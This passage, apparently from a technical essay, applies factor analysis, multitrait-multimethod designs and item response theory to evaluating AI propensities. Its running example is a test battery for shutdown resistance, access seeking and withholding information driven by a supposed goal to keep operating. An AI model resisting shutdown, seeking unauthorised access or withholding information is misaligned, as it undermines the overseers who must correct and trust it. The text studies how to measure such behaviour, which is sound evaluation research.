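An early application to language models is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The 2024 journal version covers 591 models and 12 ability tests, which the researchers sorted into four kinds: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. They planned a higher-order model with a factor for each kind and one general factor above them. The model failed because two of the four factors had negative residual variance estimates, and a variance cannot be negative.

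Ilić and Gignac then explored the data. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, and a two-factor model gave one test an impossible loading of 1.07. They chose a bifactor model with a general factor and a single group factor for knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, one of them because a diagnostic statistic suggested it. This model fitted well by most measures (CFI of 0.984, RMSEA of 0.089) and gave an omega-hierarchical of 0.94, which they describe as higher than the mid to high 0.80s typical of human intelligence tests.

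The formula above gives a lower value. According to the paper, the squared general loadings add up to 7.87, so the square of their sum can be at most 12 × 7.87 = 94.4. The published correlations imply that the sum of the 12 standardized scores has a variance of about 108, so omega-hierarchical can be at most 0.87 for an equally weighted total. That is a strong general factor, but no stronger than the one in human test scores. General ability scores also correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters in a model, so part of the factor may reflect model size.

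The final model was also partly shaped by the data it was fitted to. Ilić and Gignac got similar results in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but they drew both smaller samples from the 2,415, so these are not independent replications.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) shows that omega-hierarchical can be high even when the factor model fits poorly. The study gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item personality questionnaire, with 100 invented personas for each model to imitate. Averaged across the five traits, omega-hierarchical ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 among the models, compared with 0.79 in a human sample. The highest value was for Llama 2, where the factor model fit very poorly (CFI = 0.49, RMSEA = 0.65). Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither alpha nor omega-hierarchical is meaningful in these data.

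Fitting a one-factor model to the example battery's correlations would inflate omega from 0.74 to 0.87. The model would give every test a loading of 0.65, wrongly counting as general some of the variance that belongs to the three separate behaviors.

### Why bifactor models fit so well

The main criticism of bifactor models comes from research on mental disorders. People with symptoms of one disorder often have symptoms of others, and many researchers explain this with a general factor called p. Bifactor models of p usually fit the data better than competing models. In 2017, Wes Bonifay, Sean Lane and Steven Reise warned that good fit is weak evidence for bifactor models because they are flexible enough to fit many patterns of data, including noise. Ashley Greene and colleagues ran simulations in 2019 in which the usual fit indices tended to favor the bifactor model even when a different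 model had generated the data.

In the example battery, a one-factor model uses 9 loadings to fit 36 correlations, a higher-order model uses 12, and a bifactor model uses 18. The bifactor model is more flexible because its nine group loadings can usually match the nine correlations within behaviors exactly, whatever their source. Only the 27 correlations between behaviors can then provide evidence against the model.

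In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures on the answers of more than 4,000 language models to six capability benchmarks, repeating the analysis on 400 random samples of questions. The bifactor model fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the samples. Its median CFI was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the higher-order model and 0.70 for the one-factor model, all below the usual standard of 0.95.

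Hardy and colleagues then assigned the questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the models again. Flexible models could still fit well with these meaningless groups. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a researcher has grouped the tests correctly. In the example battery, an evaluator could group the tests by behavior, format or test developer, and a bifactor model might fit acceptably each time.

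Results in the same study partly counter this criticism. Hardy and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bifactor model had a median score of 0.91. An even more flexible version, with correlated group factors, had the best fit but scored only 0.58, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the bifactor model's predictions. However, a model with six unrelated factors and no general factor scored 0.90. Predictive success is therefore little evidence for a general factor, though other parts of the analysis support one.

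### When group factors disappear

Group factors often come out with zero or negative variance, or with loadings in the wrong direction. Michael Eid and colleagues argued in 2017 that such results are common in models with a general factor because these models treat the groups of tests as interchangeable when they are not. *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* extends the requirement that groups be interchangeable to higher-order models.

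Groups are interchangeable if researchers could replace them with others from the same population, such as randomly chosen classes of pupils, without changing what the general factor means. Evaluators choose shutdown resistance, access seeking and withholding information because each might serve a goal to keep operating, so these groups are not interchangeable. Replacing withholding information with sycophancy could change what the nine tests have in common.

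If one behavior depends only on the general source, its group factor has a true variance of zero, and the sample estimate will often be negative. The general factor also becomes hard to distinguish from that one behavior. The four-factor model that Ilić and Gignac planned failed in a related way, and the model that replaced it has no group factor for reasoning or mathematics. In the bifactor model of Hardy and colleagues, four of the six benchmark factors had reliabilities below 0.3, so those benchmarks contained little consistent information beyond the general factor.

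The bifactor S−1 model is an alternative with one fewer group factor than there are groups of tests. The researcher picks one group as a reference, and the general factor represents what the reference tests measure. Each of the other groups has a factor for what the reference tests can't predict, and these factors may correlate with each other. *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology* (Eid, 2020) discusses a study of attention-deficit and oppositional disorders in which the S−1 model gave consistent results across groups of raters and the ordinary bifactor model did not.

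For the example battery, shutdown resistance would be a natural reference. The three shutdown tests would then load 0.78 on the general factor, and the other six tests would load 0.46. This model reproduces all 36 correlations exactly, as the ordinary bifactor model does, but omega-hierarchical drops from 0.74 to 0.66. The statistic therefore depends on how the researcher defines the general factor as well as on the data. The S−1 version has the advantage of making that definition explicit. Its general factor is resistance to shutdown, and the other six tests' loadings on it show how strongly that resistance is associated with seeking access and withholding information.

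### How to judge a general factor

Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland advised researchers in 2016 to look at the strength of the general factor instead of relying on model fit. They suggest treating a set of tests as essentially one-dimensional if explained common variance is above 0.70 and the group factors leave more than 70 percent of the correlations unaffected. The example battery meets only the second condition. Its group factors leave 27 of the 36 correlations (75 percent) unaffected, but its explained common variance is 0.59. An evaluator following this advice would report three behavior scores as well as a total.

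Defenders of general factors also appeal to external validation, or checking whether the factor is related to something outside the battery. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* describes tests of whether p is associated with executive functions, the mental skills used to control attention and actions. Such a link would be hard to explain if p were only a by-product of a flexible model, but it would not show that p is a cause. The correlation of 0.72 between Petrova and Burden's factor and the AI models' capabilities is also external evidence, and it counts against interpreting the factor as a goal.

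Another check is whether the structure holds up in other samples. *One p-Factor for All?* used simulated data to test four popular models of mental disorder on 63 subgroups of a population. Only eight subgroups fitted any of the models without improper results such as negative variances, and none fitted the original bifactor model. By contrast, *The General Psychopathology Factor*, which followed people over time, found that fit indices favored the bifactor model over separate correlated factors, but it left open whether the difference in fit matters in practice.

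For AI systems, the equivalent would be to fit the same model separately to systems from different developers. If the general loadings stayed at about 0.6 in each sample, chance and overfitting would become poor explanations, but shared causes such as similar safety training could still explain the loadings.

### AI propensities

As of October 2026, no bifactor analysis of AI propensities appears to have been published, so nobody has a trustworthy omega-hierarchical for a battery like the example. The existing data sets also make such an analysis difficult. A bifactor model of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors would require estimating up to 74 loadings from 24 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models, but two of their three factors have only two benchmarks each, fewer than the three that Qiao and colleagues require.

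The published correlations constrain a higher-order model. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. If one general factor produced these correlations, refusal strictness would have to load at least 0.65 on it, because contextual harm can't load more than 1. Truthfulness could then load at most about 0.015. A general safety factor in these benchmarks would therefore be almost unrelated to whether a model answers truthfully.

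*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* has the most promising data, with 73 to 89 variants of each base model. Its factor analysis used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and favors a high loading for each test on one factor and low loadings on the rest. Varimax tends to hide a general factor by spreading it over the others. It would give each test in the example battery a loading of 0.72 on the factor for its own behavior and 0.22 on each of the other two. The study marks loadings below 0.40 as weak, so by its standard the battery would seem to contain three separate dispositions, even though a general factor accounts for 74 percent of the variance in its total score.

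## Separating goals from test methods

The bifactor models above grouped tests by behavior, but tests also share formats. In the example battery, a system that tends to argue with users may score high on all three dialogue tests, whether they concern shutdown, access or withheld information. Before treating a general factor as a goal, evaluators need to know how much of it comes from their test methods.

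### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the correlations. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit" because its score depends on both the trait and features of the procedure that could also affect tests of other traits. With only one trait or only one method, researchers can't tell these influences apart.

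The example battery already has the right design, with behaviors as traits and formats as methods. Its 36 correlations are of three kinds:

| What the two tests share | Number of correlations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 9 | Resisting shutdown in dialogue (x₂) and with tools (x₃) |
| Format only | 9 | Resisting shutdown (x₂) and seeking access (x₅), both in dialogue |
| Neither | 18 | Resisting shutdown in dialogue (x₂) and seeking access with tools (x₆) |

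Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for such a matrix, which apply to the battery as follows:

1. Tests of the same behavior in different formats should correlate substantially. This is convergent validity.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between tests that share neither behavior nor format.
3. They should also be higher than those between tests that share only a format.
4. The behaviors should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever formats the evaluator uses.

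The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, or whether tests of different things give different results.

Campbell and Fiske describe a study of attitudes toward authority that shows how relying on a single method can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which by itself suggests a general attitude toward authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlation was only 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which was measured by interview. The interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward the boss correlated at −0.10. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a general attitude.

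A goal that explains several behaviors is more like that general attitude than like a single trait. If one goal caused all the behavior in the battery, tests of different behaviors would correlate even in different formats, which could make the battery fail the second criterion. The 18 correlations between tests that share neither behavior nor format are therefore the most useful evidence for a goal.

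### Testing in only one format

Suppose each of the nine tests loads 0.5 on a general factor, which really is the goal to keep operating, and 0.6 on a factor for its format. If the factors are uncorrelated, two tests in the same format correlate at 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, and two in different formats at 0.5² = 0.25.

An evaluator who uses only dialogue sees three tests, and each pair correlates at 0.61. One factor fits them perfectly, as it often does with three tests, and each test loads on it at √0.61 = 0.78. The evaluator would conclude that the goal explains 61 percent of the variance in each test, when it explains only 25 percent.

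The choice of formats also affects how well a total score measures the goal:

| Tests in the total | Variance of the total | Share due to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Three behaviors, all in dialogue (x₂, x₅, x₈) | 6.66 | 34% |
| Three behaviors, each in a different format (x₁, x₅, x₉) | 4.50 | 50% |
| All nine tests | 33.48 | 60% |

The goal contributes (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25 to the variance of either three-test total. The dialogue total has a higher variance because the format factor adds up across its tests. An evaluator therefore measures the goal better by varying the format across the same number of tests. But with only those three varied tests, the evaluator couldn't estimate the size of the format effects.

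### Models with method factors

Researchers usually analyze these matrices with confirmatory factor models, in which they specify beforehand which tests load on which factors. The correlated-trait, correlated-method model gives each test one behavior factor and one format factor:

xᵢₖ = τᵢₖTᵢ + μᵢₖMₖ + εᵢₖ

Here Tᵢ is the factor for behavior i, Mₖ is the factor for format k, and τ (tau) and μ (mu) are the loadings. Behavior factors may correlate with each other, and so may format factors, but the model assumes no correlation between the two kinds. A goal behind several behaviors would appear as high correlations among the behavior factors.

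The model follows the logic of Campbell and Fiske closely, but it often can't be estimated. To see why, suppose that all behavior loadings equal τ, all format loadings equal μ, all behavior factors correlate at φ (phi), and all format factors correlate at ψ (psi). The three kinds of correlation are then:

- Same behavior, different formats: τ² + μ²ψ
- Different behaviors, same format: τ²φ + μ²
- Different behaviors and formats: τ²φ + μ²ψ

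There are four unknowns and only three equations, so many solutions fit equally well. In the example above, the three correlations are 0.25, 0.61 and 0.25. All of these solutions reproduce them exactly:

| Loading on the goal | Loading on the format factor | Correlation between format factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The last row has no goal. The tests correlate across formats only because the format factors correlate with one another, for example because a system that is blunt in one format tends to be blunt in the others. More test-takers wouldn't help tell the solutions apart, since all the solutions fit even the exact correlations.

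Unequal loadings can make the solution unique in principle. But if the loadings are only slightly unequal, many solutions fit almost as well as the best one, and sampling error largely determines which one the software finds. The software may fail to converge, or it may converge on an impossible value such as a negative variance. This problem is worse if the one-goal hypothesis is true. If a single goal were all that the behaviors had in common, the behavior factors would correlate at exactly 1, and sampling error would often push the estimates above 1.

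These failures are common in practice. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and to 180 simulated matrices. The model converged to a proper solution for only 24 percent of the real matrices and 22 percent of the simulated ones. For small matrices with small samples, the solutions were ill-defined in all the real cases and 90 percent of the simulated ones. Their smallest samples of schoolboys had 125 people, about five times the 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* found such problems with 17 of 18 published matrices.

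Fan and Lance (2016), in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data*, tested a rewritten version of the model that converges properly much more often. This reduces the computational problem, but rewriting a model adds no information, so it can't help an evaluator choose between the three rows of the table.

### Correlated uniquenesses

A popular alternative, the correlated uniqueness model, drops the format factors. Each test loads only on its behavior factor, and the ε terms (uniquenesses) of tests in the same format may correlate. In the example, this model would attribute 0.25 of each within-format correlation to the goal and the remaining 0.36 to correlated uniquenesses.

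Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions from this model for 99 percent of the real matrices and 96 percent of the simulated ones. The model is more stable partly because it assumes that methods have nothing in common. That assumption is a serious weakness for an evaluator looking for a goal, because the model would attribute the whole correlation of 0.25 between formats to a goal even if the last row of the table were true and there were no goal.

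### Choosing a reference format

Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, proposed a model with one fewer method factor than methods. It works like the bifactor S−1 model, but the reference is a method instead of a group of tests. Each trait factor is the true score for that trait on the reference method, meaning the score without random error.

If an evaluator chooses simulated tool use as the reference for the example battery, the shutdown resistance factor represents shutdown resistance in tool use. The multiple-choice factor represents how much more often a system picks worrying options than its behavior with tools would suggest. Tool use is a sensible reference because it is closest to the behavior evaluators worry about.

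With three or more traits and three or more methods, Eid's model has a unique solution even if all the loadings are equal. But the solution is unique because the reference method defines the trait, so the trait factors still include that method's influence. In the example, each behavior factor would have a variance of 0.61, with 0.25 from the goal and 0.36 from the tool-use format. The three behavior factors would also correlate perfectly, so an evaluator might infer one strong goal when most of the shared variance comes from the format.

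The choice of reference can also change how well the model fits. Eid reanalyzed ratings of 80 managers by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The χ² was 19.51 with self-ratings as the reference, 23.68 with supervisors' ratings and 24.73 with subordinates' ratings, each with 17 degrees of freedom. Eid recommends choosing the reference on theoretical grounds where possible. Otherwise, researchers can compare the possible references in one half of the sample and check the result in the other half.

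No model has become the accepted standard. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the correlated-method model a conceptual "gold standard" but not an empirical one, and note that experts disagree about the alternatives. They suggest using several tests for each combination of trait and method, estimating a latent variable for each combination, and applying Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between these latent variables. This corrects for measurement error. For the example battery, it would mean writing several shutdown scenarios in dialogue, several with tools, and so on. If the 39 percent of variance unique to each test were all noise, the correction would raise the correlation between formats from 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.61 = 0.41.

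### When every test shares a method

Crossing behaviors with formats doesn't separate a goal from the effects of a method that all nine tests share, such as the single language-model judge in Petrova and Burden's study. The judge's habits would look the same as a goal, as bluntness does in the bifactor example.

Marsh and Bailey include both a general trait factor and a general method factor in their list of possible models. They define each as a factor on which all the measured variables load, so the two differ only in the researcher's label. Including both in one model doesn't separate them, because a researcher can replace two uncorrelated factors that affect all the tests with two different mixtures of those factors without changing the correlations between tests.

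The problem also affects *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes splitting a language model's observed score into trait, method and error, and counts paraphrasing or translating a prompt as a method. It attributes any effect that appears under every method to the trait. That is justified only if the methods have nothing else in common, which is not the case if the same judge scores the responses under every method.

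The solution is to use several judges and cross them with the formats, so that every judge scores every format. Suppose the loading of 0.5 in the example really combines a loading of 0.3 on the goal and 0.4 on the judge's habits, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The format loading is still 0.6. If a second judge has equally strong but unrelated habits, tests of two different behaviors correlate as follows:

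| | Same judge | Different judges |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.61 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |
| Different formats | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.09 |

An evaluator who uses only one judge sees only the first column and concludes that the goal explains 25 percent of the variance in each test. The correlation of 0.09 in the bottom right corner shows that the goal explains 9 percent.

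The judges must also have different habits. If both are language models and their habits correlate at 0.5, the correlation in the bottom right corner rises to 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, nearly double the goal's real contribution. Human raters or direct records of behavior would be better. In the example battery, a log can record whether an agent kept working after a stop request (x₃), and multiple-choice answers need no judge. If a language model judged only the dialogue tests, its habits would be impossible to separate from the dialogue format, but they would stay out of the general factor.

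Evaluators could also test behavior that the goal shouldn't affect, such as using too much jargon, and have the same judge score it. If jargon scores depend on the judge's habits as strongly as the other scores do, they would correlate with shutdown scores from other formats at 0.16. Subtracting this from 0.25 leaves 0.09 as the goal's contribution, assuming the goal has no effect on jargon. The approach follows Campbell and Fiske's principle that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else.

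### Personality tests for language models

In an early study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied the convergent and discriminant criteria to language models' answers to personality questionnaires. They gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. They used 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 50 short biographies, such as that of a person who works in an animal shelter, with different instructions and answer scales. For each model, they correlated the scores on the two questionnaires across these variations. Convergent validity required a strong correlation between the two measures of the same trait. Discriminant validity required that correlation to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average.

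The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. According to a later review of the study, the convergent correlations were about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest instruction-tuned models. But the two methods were very similar, since both questionnaires asked a model to rate statements about itself and both used the same biographies. A model that followed the biography consistently would therefore produce high correlations. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability more than of validity. Serapio-García and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing that prompts designed to change a model's personality scores also changed the social media posts it wrote.

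### Self-reports and behavior

Juan Manuel Contreras tested the link between self-report and behavior more directly in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about behavior typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements for a model to rate, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

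Parallel analysis of the 240 statements suggested 19 factors, most of them small factors that Contreras attributes to method variance. He instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five, based on 100 of the items:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- Boldness: giving original, confident opinions
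- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help

The factors were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for each, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. Three language models judged all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

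If the self-reports measured behavior, they should have agreed with these ratings. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were noisy but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although its interval also included zero. Guardedness, which people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

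Even the two kinds of self-report, statements and scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders for the same behavior, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each kind of behavior had only five scenarios, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, these results fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, and a battery of only self-report statements would not have revealed the problem.

The language-model judges agreed reasonably well with people (average correlation 0.51), but their verbosity ratings were more closely correlated with the number of words in a response (0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings). For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. Contreras suggests that self-reports and language-model judges may share a bias. The evidence is tentative, since the difference was barely significant (p =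 0.04) and a single common factor could still explain the data, which covered only 25 models. If the bias is real, adding more language-model judges wouldn't remove it.

### Method effects in safety benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. Weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because researchers may reasonably define a concept such as bias in different ways. The benchmarks also weren't designed to test every concept with every method, so method effects are hard to measure precisely.

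*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found better agreement between two different kinds of test. One was AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks with tools. The other measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After controlling for scores on two knowledge tests, their results correlated at 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The study treats this as conditional evidence because the two kinds of test overlap in what they measure and some of the tool-use data are missing.

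The same study found that a system can appear safe because it always gives the same answer. On R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to identify unsafe agent behavior, a rule that always answered "unsafe" outperformed five of the systems tested. Such a system could score well on every test that rewards that answer without being better at recognizing danger.

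## Models for single choices

Each score in the example battery is a percentage calculated from single choices, such as whether a system stops or keeps working after a stop request. The percentage doesn't show which situations provoked the behavior, and an ordinary factor analysis of the yes/no answers can produce factors that don't exist. Item response theory avoids both problems by modeling each choice directly. Psychometricians developed it for exams, where each answer is right or wrong.

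### The two-parameter model

The most common version gives the probability that a system shows the behavior on an item (one question or scenario):

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ (theta) is the latent variable, as η was in the one-factor model. The item's difficulty b is the value of θ at which the behavior has a probability of one half, and its discrimination a determines how sharply the probability rises around that point.

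Suppose θ is the strength of a system's goal to keep operating, and an item tests whether the system postpones a stop request when its task is nearly finished. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the probabilities are:

| θ | a(θ − b) | Probability of postponing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | −1.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% |

The model is close to a factor model with a threshold. If a system has a continuous tendency to postpone and postpones only when that tendency exceeds a threshold, an item whose tendency loads λ on the factor has a discrimination of about 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.6 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.3.

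Two systems can show a behavior equally often and still get different values of θ. For example, if a test has two items with b = 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other with 0.5, a system that shows the behavior only on the first item gets an estimate of 0.86, and a system that shows it only on the second gets −0.86. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two models with the same accuracy of 0.833 but abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, and attributes the gap to the difficulty of the questions each answered correctly. In the two-parameter model, however, if two systems took the same questions, their estimates can differ only because of the discriminations of the items they passed, not the difficulties.

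A choice can also depend on several traits. The multidimensional form is

P = σ(aᵀθ − b)

where θ is now a list of traits, a is a list of discriminations, and aᵀθ is the sum of each trait multiplied by its discrimination. Suppose postponing a shutdown depends on the goal to keep operating and on a habit of finishing tasks, each with a discrimination of 1, and b = 2. A system with a strong goal and an average habit (2, 0), one with the reverse (0, 2), and one with a moderate amount of both (1, 1) all postpone half the time. This item alone can't tell them apart, so evaluators also need items that depend mainly on one of the two traits.

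Like the one-factor model, item response models assume that answers are independent once θ is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that language models can violate this assumption even when they answer each prompt in a fresh session, with no memory of the others, because two items can still depend on something else they share, such as a format.

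### Factors that reflect only rarity

Ordinary factor analysis starts from correlations, and the correlation between two yes/no items depends on how common each answer is. Suppose four behaviors have one common source, so that the underlying tendencies all correlate at 0.5. Ten percent of systems show each of the first two behaviors, and 90 percent show each of the other two. The correlations between the yes/no answers are then:

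- 0.25 between the two rare behaviors
- 0.25 between the two common behaviors
- 0.10 between a rare behavior and a common one

The last value is low because the correlation can be at most 0.11. Even if every system with the rare behavior also showed the common one, most systems with the common behavior would still lack the rare one.

These correlations fail the tetrad condition, because 0.25 × 0.25 is about six times 0.10 × 0.10. The first two eigenvalues are 1.46 and 1.04, so Kaiser's rule keeps two factors. An evaluator might name them "serious misconduct" and "minor misconduct" and conclude that they have different sources, although the behaviors differ only in how rare they are.

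One remedy is to estimate tetrachoric correlations, which are the correlations between the underlying tendencies. Another is to fit an item response model to the answers. Both methods require many systems. Among 24 systems, we would expect fewer than one to show both rare behaviors.

Safety data are often this lopsided. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95 percent of the time.

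Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got very different results from the two approaches when they analyzed individual prompts. A parallel analysis of the correlations among about 5,000 prompts allowed up to 22 components, while their item response models supported two or three dimensions. They attribute the extra components to having far fewer AI models than prompts. Differences in how common each response was may also have contributed.

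### When more of a trait is not better

The two-parameter model assumes that more of a trait always makes the response more likely. This is reasonable for ability, since a better mathematician is more likely to solve any given equation. The assumption can be wrong for propensities such as caution, because too little or too much of it can lead to failure.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system would get the item wrong by choosing the $500 gamble, and a very cautious one would get it wrong by choosing the certain $10.

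Similarly, in the shutdown study by Biyani and colleagues, a system with little suspicion would probably stop without checking the request's signature, and a very suspicious one might ignore the request. Checking would then be most common among moderately suspicious systems.

Unfolding models, also called ideal-point models, give each item a position on the same scale as θ. The response is most likely when the system's θ is close to that position. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the idea in 1950.

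Unfolding data can mislead a linear analysis. Suppose five systems differ only in caution, from −2 to 2, and three tests call for different amounts of it. Each system scores 10 minus the squared distance between its caution and the amount that the test requires:

| Caution (θ) | Test that needs boldness (−1) | Test that needs balance (0) | Test that needs care (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
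| −1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The balance test correlates at 0.51 with each of the other tests, which correlate at −0.48 with each other. One factor can't produce this pattern, because the squared loading of the balance test would have to be 0.51 × 0.51 / (−0.48) = −0.54, and a square can't be negative.

The algebra shows where the extra factor comes from. If d is the amount of caution that a test needs, then

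−(θ − d)² = 2dθ − θ² − d²

Every score therefore combines θ and θ². These two are uncorrelated across the five systems, so a linear analysis gives two components, with 51 and 49 percent of the variance, although the systems differ in only one way. The extra component measures how far a system is from the middle of the scale. An evaluator who used this analysis to count dispositions would overestimate their number.

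### Fitting a hill-shaped curve

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a′(bᵤ − θ))

Each item has a demand interval from bₗ to bᵤ, and a system is likely to succeed on the item if its propensity falls within that interval. The constant A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the interval, makes the probability of success 1 at the midpoint. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability near one half at both ends. As one end goes to infinity, the formula approaches the two-parameter model.

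The gamble above has an interval from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, a system at −1 always makes the best choice. The probability of making that choice is 54 percent at either end of the interval and 17 percent one unit beyond either end.

In ordinary item response theory, researchers usually estimate item parameters from the answers of many test-takers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 read each item and assign the interval, using a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3. They could then estimate θ for a single system without comparing it with others.

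They wrote roughly 250 three-option items for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond one's knowledge). They tested 12 models with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that pushed the propensity to different levels. For most models and propensities, the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose extraversion hardly responded to the prompts (a correlation of 0.12).

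These results show that the method can detect a propensity that researchers have induced, but not that the four propensities are separate. In the published estimates for the 12 models without a system prompt, five of the six correlations between propensities lie between −0.26 and 0.40, but preferring red correlates with extraversion at 0.76. The same three models have the highest values on both. Nothing obvious connects these two propensities, so the common item format or another shared influence is at least as likely an explanation as a common trait. With 12 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for this correlation is also wide, at about 0.33 to 0.93.

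Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict behavior on other tasks. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, first using only the capabilities each question demands and then adding its propensity demands. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding propensity demands improved the average prediction score (0.5 is chance) by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it had not been trained on, and a negligible 0.0015 otherwise.

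The gains are small. They are stronger evidence for the annotations than for a hill-shaped response curve, because the classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that assumes no particular shape for the curve.

### Twenty-eight assumed dimensions

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, cooperativeness, Machiavellianism and values such as security. GPT-4o generated the battery's 8,376 items from rubrics written by experts.

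The model assumes the 28 dimensions, which the experts chose from earlier research, mostly on humans. They designed each set of items to measure only one propensity. The paper doesn't estimate θ for any AI system, so it contains no correlations that could show whether the propensities are distinct. Some might not be, since the battery has separate scales for need for power and power as a value, and for need for achievement and achievement as a value. According to the paper, whether this distinction holds for artificial agents remains to be shown.

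The paper tested whether a second model, GPT-5.1, would assign each item the demand interval that the generator had intended. The intervals matched exactly for 30.5 percent of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 percent. This is evidence that the items follow the rubrics, but not evidence about the propensities, because the generator and GPT-5.1 worked from the same rubrics.

The items can't test the hill-shaped curve either. Every intended interval, such as −2 to +3, extends to one end of the scale, so on some items a system can have only too little of the propensity, and on the others only too much. The two-parameter model would therefore be enough for each item, with a negative discrimination where less is better.

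The 28 propensities don't include resistance to shutdown. Of the behaviors in the example battery, seeking access is closest to the two power scales, and withholding information is closest to Machiavellianism. An evaluator could use the method to write a shutdown scale, but would still need to test it on enough systems to find out whether its θ correlates with those of the other scales.

### Choices between two motives

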